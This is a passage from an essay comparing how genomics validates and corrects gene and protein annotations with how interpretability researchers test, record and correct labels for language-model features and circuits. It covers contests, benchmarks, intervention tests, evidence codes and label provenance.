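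The programs that used RNA and protein evidence did best, perhaps partly because the curators had built the answer key from the same kinds of evidence. The contest also wasn't completely blind. *CONTRAST*, which describes a later program scored on the same regions, notes that many of the genes there were already well annotated before the contest began.

Guigó's group then examined whether the "false" predictions were really false, a question GASP had left open. Laboratories tested 221 predicted exons outside the existing annotation and confirmed only 3.2% of them, about seven. So most of the extra predictions were probably mistakes, although a test that looks for RNA will miss a gene that is inactive in the cells sampled.

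Seventeen groups took part in a third contest, which used the worm *C. elegans*. *nGASP* (Coghlan, Fiedler and colleagues, 2008) reports that the most accurate programs were again those that combined several sources of evidence.

### Predicting functions before anyone publishes them

The GASP organisers had also invited predictions of what the genes do, but gave up on scoring them because biologists knew too little about the proteins. CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, avoids this problem by waiting for new experiments. The organisers publish a long list of proteins and set a deadline, after which nobody can change a prediction. Over the following months, biologists who may not know about the contest publish experiments on some of the proteins, and the organisers score the predictions against the results.

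Nobody can copy or memorise the answers, since they don't exist yet. But few proteins get an answer. The first round began in 2010 with about 48,000 proteins, and the organisers could score the 54 competing methods on only 866 of them.

Each prediction is a Gene Ontology term with a confidence between 0 and 1. The organisers choose a threshold *t*, ignore predictions below it, and calculate precision (the share of predicted terms that experiments support) and recall (the share of supported terms that the program predicted). The main score is the best balance of the two at any threshold:

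*F* = max over *t* of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the first round, the best methods clearly beat the older practice of copying terms from the closest BLAST match. Progress had slowed by the third round. Predictions of molecular function and biological process had improved slightly since the second, but predictions of a protein's location in the cell had not. The fifth round, in 2023, moved to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and a sixth opened there in October 2025.

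CAFA's main weakness is that it treats a function nobody has tested as a function the protein doesn't have. Suppose a program correctly predicts ten terms for a protein, but biologists have published evidence for only four by the time of scoring. The program's precision is then 40%, while a program that predicted only those four would get 100%. This effect is systematic because biologists prefer some proteins and some kinds of experiment, so programs score higher when they predict the functions biologists tend to study.

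In the third round, researchers partly addressed this problem by switching off genes across the whole genomes of a yeast and a bacterium and recording which mutants could no longer form biofilms or, in the bacterium's case, move. For those few functions, a gene with no recorded effect had at least been tested. Such a screen can still miss a gene whose function another gene takes over, but it removes most of the guesswork about what a missing label means. It also takes far more work than waiting for other researchers to publish results.

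### Agreement with published circuits

Nobody has run a contest of this kind for circuit labels. The nearest equivalent is to test whether software reaches the same conclusions as people about a circuit they have already analysed. Those conclusions are already public, however, and Haklay and colleagues show that this causes considerable problems.

They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, and gave it the components of the six published circuits described earlier. The agent had to work out what each component does, given 20 prompts for the task. It could look at a head's attention patterns, run activation patching, look up each token's position, and use the logit lens, which translates a component's output directly into the words that output makes more likely.

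In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and designs experiments to distinguish between them. The agent decides when to stop, then writes a short description of the component. Another call to Claude groups the components using only the descriptions and the evidence the agent cited. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

For comparison, the researchers tested a "one-shot" system in which the same model could not choose experiments. They ran the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen substitutes for the patching, and Claude wrote a description from the results in a single pass.

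GPT-5 then judged each description by picking the published description that matched it best. The researchers also compared the groups directly with the published groups, pairing them so that as many components as possible agreed.

Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system despite all its extra experiments. The experiments may have added little, or the scoring may not measure what they added.

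The agent's work on head 9.9 of GPT-2 small suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. Wang and colleagues had labelled the head a name mover, which copies the name it attends to. The agent tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. If true, this adds useful detail to the published label, but the judge could only count the description as a match or a mismatch.

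The agent also wrote that the head "identifies" the recipient. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier heads do most of the identifying, by steering this head's attention away from the repeated name. A judge choosing among six descriptions would probably still pick "name mover", so this scoring can miss a mistake about which component does what.

Choosing from a short list also makes some tasks very easy. The published circuit for the greater-than task has two groups, one containing all the attention heads and the other all the MLP layers. A system could sort that circuit perfectly from the components' names, without running any experiments.

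Published labels can also be inaccurate for individual heads. When Haklay and colleagues re-tested the 40 "value fetcher" heads in the entity-tracking circuit, only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half the cases. One did so in 90% of cases and another in 2%. Each prompt contains several objects, so a head that attends most strongly to the right one 30% of the time may still be doing something relevant, and the group label has some basis. But a system that described the weaker heads accurately would score lower for departing from that label.

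### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, without tools or web access. Its answer listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, by layer and number, but wrongly added one other head and placed one of the 16 in a second, incorrect group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

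Nothing in the agent's analyses would have revealed this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although one from the one-shot system used the term "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published answers perfectly, and people might easily have taken the mismatches as a sign that the systems were working from the evidence.

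Claude said it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but when the researchers asked how such a circuit might work, it described steps broadly like the published ones. A capable model can guess that some components must link objects to boxes and others must look up the right box. Matching the published steps on this task is therefore also weak evidence, because a system could often do so without learning anything from its experiments.

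To find out whether memory explained the results on the indirect-object task, the researchers corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

The systems received the true results at *α* = 0 and only noise at *α* = 1. They also received the identity of the head at every level, so a model that relied only on memorized information would have scored the same throughout.

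Scores barely changed at moderate levels of noise and fell sharply once *α* passed 0.7, so both systems depended on the evidence. Memory could explain the flat part of the curve, but so could good inference. In one prompt, head 9.9 puts 87% of its attention on the correct name, "Ryan". At *α* = 0.7, that name keeps about 26%, while the shuffle moves 61% to some other word. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the wrong word changes from prompt to prompt while the correct name keeps its share, so anyone comparing ten prompts could still see the pattern.

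The experiment covers only one circuit and can't rule out that memory helped Claude make sense of real evidence. Anyone using agreement as a test should first ask the model what it knows about the published result. The problem will probably get worse as more circuit papers enter the training data.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has two separable parts. One pair of weight matrices (query and key) decides which words it attends to, and another pair (value and output) decides what it passes on. The researchers swapped each part in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

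*d* = ½ × (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The subscripts stand for the two kinds of swap. The distance *d* is zero if neither swap has any effect.

With these distances the researchers could score any grouping of heads. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

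*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows two average scores for each system: the mean over its runs, followed by the score for its best run.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 |
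| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task. The published groups beat the systems' averages on four of the five tasks and roughly tied on the other, but even the published groups are loose. For coloured objects they score 0.02, so the heads are hardly closer to their own group than to the next closest group. Either the human grouping is poor or the measure doesn't capture what the heads have in common. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but not be interchangeable, because each has learned to work with the activations of its own layer.

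The researchers checked whether runs with higher silhouette scores also agreed better with the published groups. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated) was 0.74 for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for the one in Pythia-160M. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for the other three tasks. The silhouette score could help someone choose the best of several runs, though not reliably on every circuit.

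Haklay and colleagues call the silhouette-score measure a proof of concept. It works only for attention heads and doesn't use the descriptions, so a system that grouped the three name movers together and called them "punctuation detectors" would get the same score as one that labeled them correctly.

### Testing the words themselves

Explanation scores test the description, but Huang and colleagues showed that a wrong label can get a perfect score if the sampled passages contain no counterexample. The remedy is to choose text for which the label and its most plausible alternatives give different predictions.

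Establishing that the model uses a component for anything takes an intervention, because even a perfect description of when the component is active doesn't show this. Some interventions are much more informative than others.

The simplest test is to switch a component off. In the agent's experiments, removing head 9.9's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 8 to 16 percentage points. The head evidently helps, but we would expect a drop whether it copies names, detects recipients or merely marks where the sentence is going, so the result gives almost no reason to prefer one of those labels. A result of no effect is ambiguous too, because the component may be irrelevant or a backup may have taken over, as happened when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

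Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt can reveal more, if researchers predict the new answer in advance. Suppose they take a head's output from a prompt about Germany's capital and insert it into one about Italy's. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the head matters, and if "Berlin" becomes more likely, the head carries information about which country the prompt concerns. If nothing changes, the head may have produced the same output on both prompts, so Haklay and colleagues instructed their agent to try several different substitutes before drawing a conclusion.

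The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" was a test of this kind, and very few wrong labels would have led anyone to expect that answer. When Birardi and Paulo did similar swaps between states, random features from the same layers never produced the intended answer.

Comparison with random features is a weak test, however, because a wrong label that somebody might propose is likely to be close to the truth. A group labelled "Texas" might represent "the state under discussion, whichever it is", or "Texas, but only in questions about geography". Researchers could rule out the first by checking whether the group is also active on prompts about Ohio, and the second by repeating the swap in a story or a recipe. An intervention tests a label only against the alternatives that its designers thought of. Amplifying features strongly is also risky, because it can put a model into a state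 that no ordinary text would produce.

### Models with a planted circuit

Researchers can get a reliable set of correct labels by building the model themselves. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The program might reverse a list or count how often each letter occurs. It determines the purpose of every component, so researchers know the correct label for each one.

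When researchers plant a known circuit in a model, they can count the components that a method wrongly includes and those it misses, which they cannot do with any certainty in an ordinary model. They can also check whether a labeller's description of a component matches the variable that the planted program stores there. This check is closer to a gold standard for labels than anything else in the field.

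But compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable a separate space in the activations, so there is little of the superposition that makes trained models hard to read. A method could do well on Tracr models because they are easier to read.

InterpBench (2024) makes the weights more realistic by training a transformer to implement a known circuit, so the weights come from training, as in a normal model. The training includes interventions that swap the value of one component. If the component is in the intended circuit, the model's output has to change in the way the circuit predicts. If it is outside the circuit, the output has to stay the same.

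Real models have backups, shortcuts and components that work against the answer. The second requirement removes these complications, because the training penalises anything outside the intended circuit for having an effect. The planted circuits are also small enough for a person to specify. A method that fails on them has a serious problem, but success shows only that the method can recover a simple mechanism with clear boundaries. It may still fail on a model that reaches "Austin" by two routes at once.

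### Shared benchmarks

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks and models, with a public leaderboard and some test data held back. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

The first part keeps a proposed circuit, replaces everything else with values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives:

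*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the model's preference for the right answer. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit alone, and 0 for a model with every component replaced, then *f* is 0.75. MIB reports two scores, each averaged over circuits of different sizes. The first is *f*, so higher is better. The second is the distance between *f* and 1, which penalises a circuit for favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does.

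Neither score depends on the labels, so a research group could rank first on this part of the benchmark with circuits whose components it had labelled wrongly or not at all.

The benchmark's second part comes closer to testing a label. In a multiple-choice question, the model might store the position of the right answer ("the third option") or its letter ("C"). Prompts that use unusual letters for the options make it possible to tell which. Researchers propose where a variable is stored, copy the activations there from one prompt to another, and check whether the model's choice changes as it should if the proposal is right. Methods trained to locate a named variable did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that feature labels will name what a model is computing.

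The BlackboxNLP workshop ran MIB as a shared task in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and improved on earlier results, partly by combining methods, much as the best gene finders combine kinds of evidence. Only one team entered the part on variables, with two methods. By comparison, twelve groups took part in GASP and eighteen in EGASP. When many contestants disagree with a benchmark, its organisers learn a lot about its faults, but MIB has had few contestants so far.

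### Checking a circuit against living cells

Tests of labels in language models all rely on the model itself, because nobody has an independent record of the intermediate steps it should take, such as those between "Dallas" and "Austin". Labels in models of cells can also be checked against what biologists know about cells.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced the effects of switching off 30 well-annotated features in each of several layers of two cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. This smaller study preceded his exhaustive mapping of one Geneformer layer. He found 96,892 connections across four sets of experiments, but only 38% were between two features that both had biological annotations.

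The circuits looked very good by the usual standards. A feature labelled "DNA repair" strongly affected a feature for the kinetochore, a structure that cells use to divide, and real cells do stop dividing when their DNA is damaged. In Geneformer, 53% of the connections between annotated features joined features that shared at least one annotation. This criterion is lenient, since some pairs shared more than 100. A stricter check compared the two models and found 1,142 pairs of connected biological processes in both, against about 107 expected by chance.

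Kendiukhov then tested whether the circuits could predict what happens in real cells. For each of the 47,418 connections that had gene annotations, he used the ten genes most associated with each feature to make predictions about pairs of genes. If switching off one feature weakens another, silencing a gene from the first should lower the activity of genes from the second. He checked these predictions against an existing experiment that had silenced 2,023 genes, one at a time, in human leukaemia cells. His predictions included 599 of those genes, so he could check 282,250 pairs.

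The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted size of an effect had almost no relationship to the real size (a correlation of 0.038). For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the genes that responded were over-represented among the predicted ones at the 5% significance level, but chance alone would produce about 30 such results. Using only the connections found in both models raised the accuracy to just 57.3%.

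Even the 56.4% may flatter the circuits, because guessing gives 50% only if rises and falls are equally common in the predictions or in the cells. Suppose that 80% of the predictions are for a fall, close to the share of weakening effects in Kendiukhov's main Geneformer experiment, and that 60% of genes really do fall. Predictions with no knowledge of which gene affects which would then be right

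0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of the time. The 60% is invented, but it shows how small an imbalance would be enough to account for the whole result.

The predictions could have failed even if the circuits describe the models accurately. A correct prediction about a cell also requires that the gene lists describe the features and that the model has learned which genes control which. Kendiukhov attributes the failure mainly to the models not having learned this. Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of which genes are active together, and genes can be active together without either controlling the other. The laboratory data could also hide some true effects, because they show cells that have already settled into a new state, when the direct effects of silencing a gene have mixed with the indirect ones.

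The interventions may have been sound tests of the models, but "DNA repair affects the kinetochore" describes a computation, and it would be a mistake to read it as a discovery about cells. The study also shows that a circuit making sense is weak evidence that it is right about biology. Experts recognised the labels, the connections matched the textbooks and two models agreed, yet the circuits had almost no ability to predict the result of an experiment.

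### What a pass allows one to say

The contests and benchmarks score a program or method. The result applies to an individual label only if that label resembles the ones in the test. The other tests can apply to a single label or group.

| Test | What a pass supports | How a wrong label can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-finding contest | The program finds about this share of genes in similar DNA | The answer key contains the same mistake |
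| CAFA | The program predicts functions that nobody has yet published | The wrong function goes untested, so the protein is never scored |
| Agreement with a published circuit | The label matches what experts concluded | The experts were wrong, or the labeller remembered or guessed their answer |
| Swapping heads | The heads in a group are interchangeable on these prompts | The whole group has the same wrong description |
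| Explanation score | The label predicts activity on text like the test passages | The passages contain no counterexamples |
| Switching a component off | The component matters for this answer | Most rival labels predict the same drop |
| Inserting a value from another prompt | The component carries the named information on these prompts | A slightly broader or narrower label predicts the same answer |
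| Planted circuit | The method recovers simple, known mechanisms | The mechanism in a real model is messier |
| MIB, circuit part | The chosen components account for the behaviour | The test doesn't use the labels |
| Gene silencing | The model, circuit and gene lists together predict real cells | Rises or falls are so common that a blind guess often succeeds |

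## Recording evidence and correcting labels

A test result helps later readers only if it is recorded with the label. Provenance is the record of where a label came from, including any label it was copied from. Correct labels need provenance too. Suppose a database has 1,000 proteins labelled "flavin reductase", and programs copied half of the labels from protein A and half from protein B. Biologists then discover that A is a different enzyme. If each entry includes its label's source, curators can pick out the 500 doubtful labels. Without that record, they would have to doubt all 1,000, including the correct ones copied from B.

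### Evidence codes

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts evidence codes into six categories, from experiments to automatic assignment. The table shows which codes different kinds of evidence would receive for the human enzyme BLVRB and the similar fish protein imagined earlier.

| Evidence | Code | What a reader can trace |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory measured the human enzyme's reaction | IDA (direct assay) | The paper |
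| Researchers altered the human gene and saw what changed | IMP (mutant phenotype) | The paper |
| A curator judged the fish protein similar enough to the human one | ISS (sequence similarity) | The human protein |
| Curators used a family tree to infer that an ancestor of both proteins had the function | IBA (ancestor) | The experiments on the fish protein's relatives |
| A program matched the fish protein to a family model | IEA (electronic annotation) | The model, but usually no experiment |

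For an ISS annotation, *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* requires curators to give a stable identifier for the similar gene, which must itself have experimental evidence. This prevents curators from copying an annotation that was itself only inferred from similarity.

IEA is the only evidence code for annotations that no curator has reviewed individually. Many of these come from InterPro2GO, in which curators link a family model to a GO term and a program gives the term to every protein that matches the model. According to *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, a separate reference code identifies the automatic method that produced each annotation, so a reader can look up the method even when there is no experiment.

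The codes describe the kind of evidence and don't rank its quality. *NoGOA* cites a comparison of automatic (IEA) annotations with annotations based on an author's untraceable statement. The automatic annotations were much more reliable for molecular function, even though curators had reviewed the others.

Curators can also add the qualifier NOT, which records that a protein lacks a function. This is useful when a protein closely resembles an enzyme but showed no such activity in the relevant assay, because someone who notices the resemblance might otherwise add the function again.

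### Who can correct an entry

UniProt's curators revise reviewed entries directly but correct unreviewed ones mostly through the rules that annotate them. In early 2020 the average rule supplied about 111,000 annotations, so correcting one rule could change that many annotations at the next release.

When someone reports a mistake in a GenBank annotation, GenBank's curators can recommend a correction, but only the submitter can make it. RefSeq's staff can correct their own version of the same sequence, but the original in GenBank stays unchanged.

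Whether a correction reaches the copies depends on how the records are linked. Goudey and colleagues explain that when one record is generated from another within the same group of databases, an update to the original usually reaches the derived record in the same release. When someone has only used one record to annotate another, the databases often don't store the link, and the copied annotation stays wrong.

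Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank. About 73% had structured information about where their annotations came from. Of these, 10%, or 9 million records, cited a source that GenBank had since removed or merged with another.

Goudey and colleagues treat the 10% as a lower bound on the share of records that missed a correction. The figure is incomplete because it leaves out sources that were corrected but not removed, and because many records cited a source without giving its version. But some of the missing sources were only duplicates, and annotations copied from them may be correct.

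Even trivial errors are hard to remove completely. In 2022 the misspelling "putaitve" remained in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records, although submitters and curators had corrected many of the early cases. Anyone can find this misspelling with a text search, which isn't true of a wrongly assigned function.

### Finding errors through links between records

An obvious way to find wrong labels is to look for similar proteins with conflicting information. Goudey and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of eight nearly identical proteins, six recorded as coming from the worm *C. elegans* and two as human. The two human labels are probably wrong. But existing programs often search for labels that are very rare within a group, in some cases as rare as 1%, so they could miss two out of eight. The researchers propose adding more distant relatives and records from other databases to the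 comparison, giving less weight to weaker similarities.

Another approach is to measure how similar an annotated protein is to one that has been tested experimentally. Goudey and colleagues compared each of 10.6 million bacterial proteins with EC numbers to the most similar tested protein that had the same EC number. About 2 million (19%) shared less than 35% of their amino acids with that protein. Many of their annotations may still be right, but curators with limited time could sensibly check these first.

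Some errors show up as unlikely combinations of annotations. Artamonova, Frishman and Frishman (2007), in *Applying negative rule mining to improve genome annotation*, searched an automatically annotated database called PEDANT for rules of the form "proteins with annotation X don't have annotation Y". The strength of a rule is

strength = *n*(X without Y) / *n*(X)

In one case, 1,560 proteins had a particular pair of functional labels, and all but two were at least 120 amino acids long. The rule that proteins with both labels are "not short" therefore has a strength of 1,558 / 1,560, or about 0.999, and the two exceptions are worth rechecking.

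Another rule was that bacterial proteins don't belong to intracellular transport vesicles, small compartments that bacteria generally lack. All four exceptions to this rule were wrong labels copied from similar proteins. Exceptions can also be correct. Operons, groups of genes that a cell copies into RNA together, are typical of bacteria, but *C. elegans* has some too.

Almost all the exceptions to strong negative rules involved at least one wrong annotation. In earlier work on PEDANT with positive rules ("proteins with X also have Y"), 68% of the exceptions were errors. The negative rules were more precise but flagged only about 0.6% of the annotations copied by similarity. The positive rules had missed two thirds of the errors that the negative rules found. Neither kind of rule is likely to catch an error that has spread through a whole protein family, because the error would then look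 like the normal pattern.

Checking a record against the papers it cites can also reveal errors. In *Literature consistency of bioinformatics sequence databases is effective for assessing record quality*, Bouadjenek, Verspoor and Zobel (2017) used each GenBank record's description as a search query. If the record is correct, the papers it cites should match the query well. One record that GenBank had removed was labelled as gorilla DNA but cited a paper about chimpanzees.

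The researchers calculated 24 measures of agreement and looked for remaining records that resembled the ones GenBank had removed for lack of support in the literature. A trained student checked 83 of these similar records against their papers and found problems in 21 (25%), compared with 7 of 100 records chosen at random. The true rates may be higher, since the student also found no problems in 8 of 17 records that GenBank had already removed.

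### How long errors last

Bouadjenek and colleagues found that GenBank removed records when they were, on average, about a month old. That average covers only the errors that someone caught, so it doesn't show how long errors usually last. GenBank had removed 427 of the 162,913 records in the study, or 0.26%, while the student found problems in 7% of the random sample. Some of those problems were too small to justify removal, but the gap suggests that a record still in GenBank after its first few weeks is unlikely to be checked again.

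The mislabelled sequences that submitters almost never corrected, and the enzymes that were labelled with the wrong function for more than 20 years, also suggest that errors can last a long time. Their typical lifetime is hard to calculate because nobody has a list of the undiscovered errors.

### What Neuronpedia records with a label

Feature catalogues have some of the same problems. Neuronpedia shows most automatic labels with the names of the labelling method and the language model that wrote them. The methods have their own pages. The page for *np_max-act-logits*, for example, links to the exact version of the code and explains that the labelling model is given 24 tokens around each peak in activation and the ten words the feature most promotes.

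Some labels also have scores. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a score that averages two rates, how often a judge correctly says the feature was active and how often it correctly says the feature was inactive. The test uses 100 passages that activate the feature, spread across ten levels of activation, and 100 that don't. A researcher could use this documentation to repeat the test.

A single feature can have conflicting labels. Neuronpedia lists three for feature 16268 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B: "legal and scientific text patterns", "code-related text" and "random assortment of texts". The same language model wrote all three using different methods. The disagreement is a useful warning, but the page shows no scores or dates to help a reader choose among them.

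A feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B has the label 'say "explanation"', but Neuronpedia lists both the method and the model used to label it as "unknown". The words the feature promotes most include "Philippine", "Indonesian" and "Honolulu". The label may describe an effect that this list doesn't capture, but readers can't check by repeating the labelling method because they don't know what it was.

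A stored score isn't enough to show that a label is good, either. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed 50 automatic labels and rejected 19. Only two of those were factually wrong. Most of the others were too broad or too narrow, or described the feature's input when its main role was to predict the next word.

Experts then wrote careful labels for 27 features, and a language model used these labels to judge which passages activated each feature. The experts' labels scored 58% and the automatic ones 85%. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a fuller description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. A catalogue that kept only the highest-scoring label would have discarded the fuller description.

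### Disputing, replacing and losing labels

According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, users can vote on a label, comment on the feature or add their own label. The page doesn't describe any way to mark a label as withdrawn. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lets contributors email a request to delete their own data, but this privacy right doesn't cover wrong labels added by others.

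Neuronpedia has replaced labels in bulk. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a labelling method that also uses the words a feature promotes. Under the new method, one feature's label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities", and another's changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8".

Neuronpedia ran the new method on layers 16 to 25 of one set of Gemma-2-2B transcoders and made the new labels the default in attribution graphs. The model has 26 layers, so a graph could mix labels from two methods. Keeping the old labels beside the new ones on the feature pages preserves the history, but a reader may not realise that the new labels were meant to replace the old ones.

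Corrections on the site also don't automatically reach copies elsewhere. Researchers can download labels, import them into their own installations of Neuronpedia or train explainers on them. As with GenBank, someone would have to know where the copies are before correcting them.

Attribution graphs preserve even less of the evidence. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that researchers may compare a feature's activity across dozens of contexts before deciding what it represents. They then type a name such as "Texas" under the supernode. The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires a text label for each node but has no standard field for the label's author, evidence or score. The graph's creator and date are optional. Neuronpedia also lets users amplify or suppress a supernode to test it, but the format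 has no standard place for the result.

Labels don't automatically carry over when researchers retrain the dictionary, the set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has learned. A Neuronpedia identifier combines the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. Feature 650 in a retrained dictionary may have nothing to do with feature 650 in the old one, and the old feature may have split into several or have no clear counterpart. The old labels remain valid for the old dictionary, but researchers have to label the new one from scratch or show which of its features correspond to the old ones.

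### A proposed evidence record for a circuit label

The proposed record below is loosely modelled on the Gene Ontology's. The right-hand column applies it to the "Texas" supernode that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Field | Entry for "Texas" |
|---|---|
| Components | Identifiers of every feature in the group, with the versions of the model and transcoder |
| Claim | Represents Texas as the state in question |
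| Scope | The prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" |
| Labelled by | Anthropic researchers, by hand, 2025 |
| Kind of evidence | Text examples; intervention |
| Results | Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the group; replacing Texas with California changed the answer to "Sacramento" |
| Open questions | Does the same replacement work in a story or a recipe? |
| Based on | The labels of the individual features, with their versions |
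| Status | Current (other options: disputed, replaced, withdrawn) |

The "scope" field keeps readers from mistaking a label that researchers tested on one prompt for a general fact about the model. The "results" field should also include failed tests, for the same reason that genome curators use NOT.

"Based on" serves the same purpose as the source identifier in an ISS annotation. If someone discovered that one of the Texas features responds to cowboys, researchers could search for its identifier to find every supernode that includes it, then check whether those groups still make sense without it. The Sacramento result would still stand, because it came from an intervention on the whole group, but the explanation of why the intervention worked might need to change.

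An automated pipeline could record most of this with little extra work, because it already has the identifiers, software versions, prompts and scores. People would mainly need to write the scope and keep the status up to date. The status is the field most likely to become outdated, since someone has to notice a problem and have permission to change the entry. A catalogue could let anyone mark a label as disputed but allow only its maintainers to withdraw it, so that corrections wouldn't depend on the original submitter as they do in GenBank.

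## Which lessons from genomics apply to circuit analysis

The case for borrowing from genomics is an argument by analogy:

1. Automated gene annotation spread errors because programs copied labels that nobody had tested, and databases often kept no record of the copying.
2. Automated circuit labelling works in much the same way.
3. So circuit labelling needs the safeguards that biologists adopted, or should have.

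Statement 1 is well supported but incomplete. Shared misspellings such as "putaitve" show that labels were copied. But some of the rise in wrong labels probably came from sequencing projects that submitted proteins that were harder to label, and better records wouldn't have prevented that part of the rise. Statement 3 also depends on the safeguards being worth the resources they take, which has to be judged separately for each one.

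The main doubts are about statement 2. In both fields, software writes most of the labels, and few of them have passed a test that a wrong label would fail. But the fields also differ in several ways, some of which weaken the conclusion and some of which strengthen it.

### Similar features without a common ancestor

Biologists copy labels between similar proteins because similarity usually means common descent. Similar features in a language model have no common ancestor, and when Li and colleagues copied labels between them, the results were poor.

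Copying labels does little damage in practice, because hardly anyone fills a feature catalogue that way. Errors are more likely to spread through the labeller. If one language model writes every label and gets a concept wrong, the same mistake can appear in thousands of labels, even on features that don't resemble each other.

Some models do have a common ancestor. Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, so they know which model it came from, while biologists have to infer descent. But descent doesn't guarantee that a function has stayed the same. The parasite's lactate dehydrogenase descends from an enzyme with a different function, and further training could change a feature in a similar way.

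Unrelated models might also come to represent the world in similar ways, an idea called the "platonic representation hypothesis". In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a short blog post from November 2026, tsogt defends this hypothesis and concludes that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. Even if that is right, a general similarity between two models doesn't show which feature in one matches which feature in the other. When Meng and colleagues borrowed an explainer from a larger Gemma model, at most a third of its labels agreed with the existing ones.

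### Cheap experiments and short-lived models

Biologists have to leave most annotations untested, but circuit researchers have much less reason to, because they can run tests quickly. Rembeza and Engqvist lost nearly half of their chosen proteins before they could test them, while Kendiukhov switched off 4,065 features in 17.7 hours, or about 16 seconds each. At that speed, one machine could test a million features in six months, and a hundred machines could do it in two days. A large language model would take longer per feature.

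Experiments that are quick to run can still be hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists "self-repair" among the obstacles to understanding models. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. Much of the effort also shifts from running the experiment to thinking of the rival labels it should rule out. And outside researchers can't run the experiment on a model whose weights are secret.

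Models also have much shorter useful lives than genomes. The human gene BLVRB will be essentially the same in twenty years, so a curator's work on it keeps its value. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024 and has since replaced it several times. A wrong label on one of its features had little time to spread, and a careful record of that label would have little use today.

However, researchers reuse some labels long after the model is obsolete. Wang and colleagues published their GPT-2 circuit in 2022, and Haklay and colleagues were still using it as an answer key in 2026. Researchers have also used labels for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, to train explainers that can label other models' features. Labels used as answer keys or training data therefore deserve much more of a curator's attention than the average label in a catalogue.

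### Where one feature ends and another begins

Genes have fairly clear boundaries, although curators of the fly genome still had to merge and split hundreds of them. But a feature's boundaries depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. Google DeepMind reports that larger sparse autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. So a catalogue could omit concepts that the model uses even if every label in it is right, and rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal the gap.

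Circuits are even less well defined. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes at first thinking that deciding where a circuit begins and ends was a detail to settle later, but eventually seeing it as the main problem.

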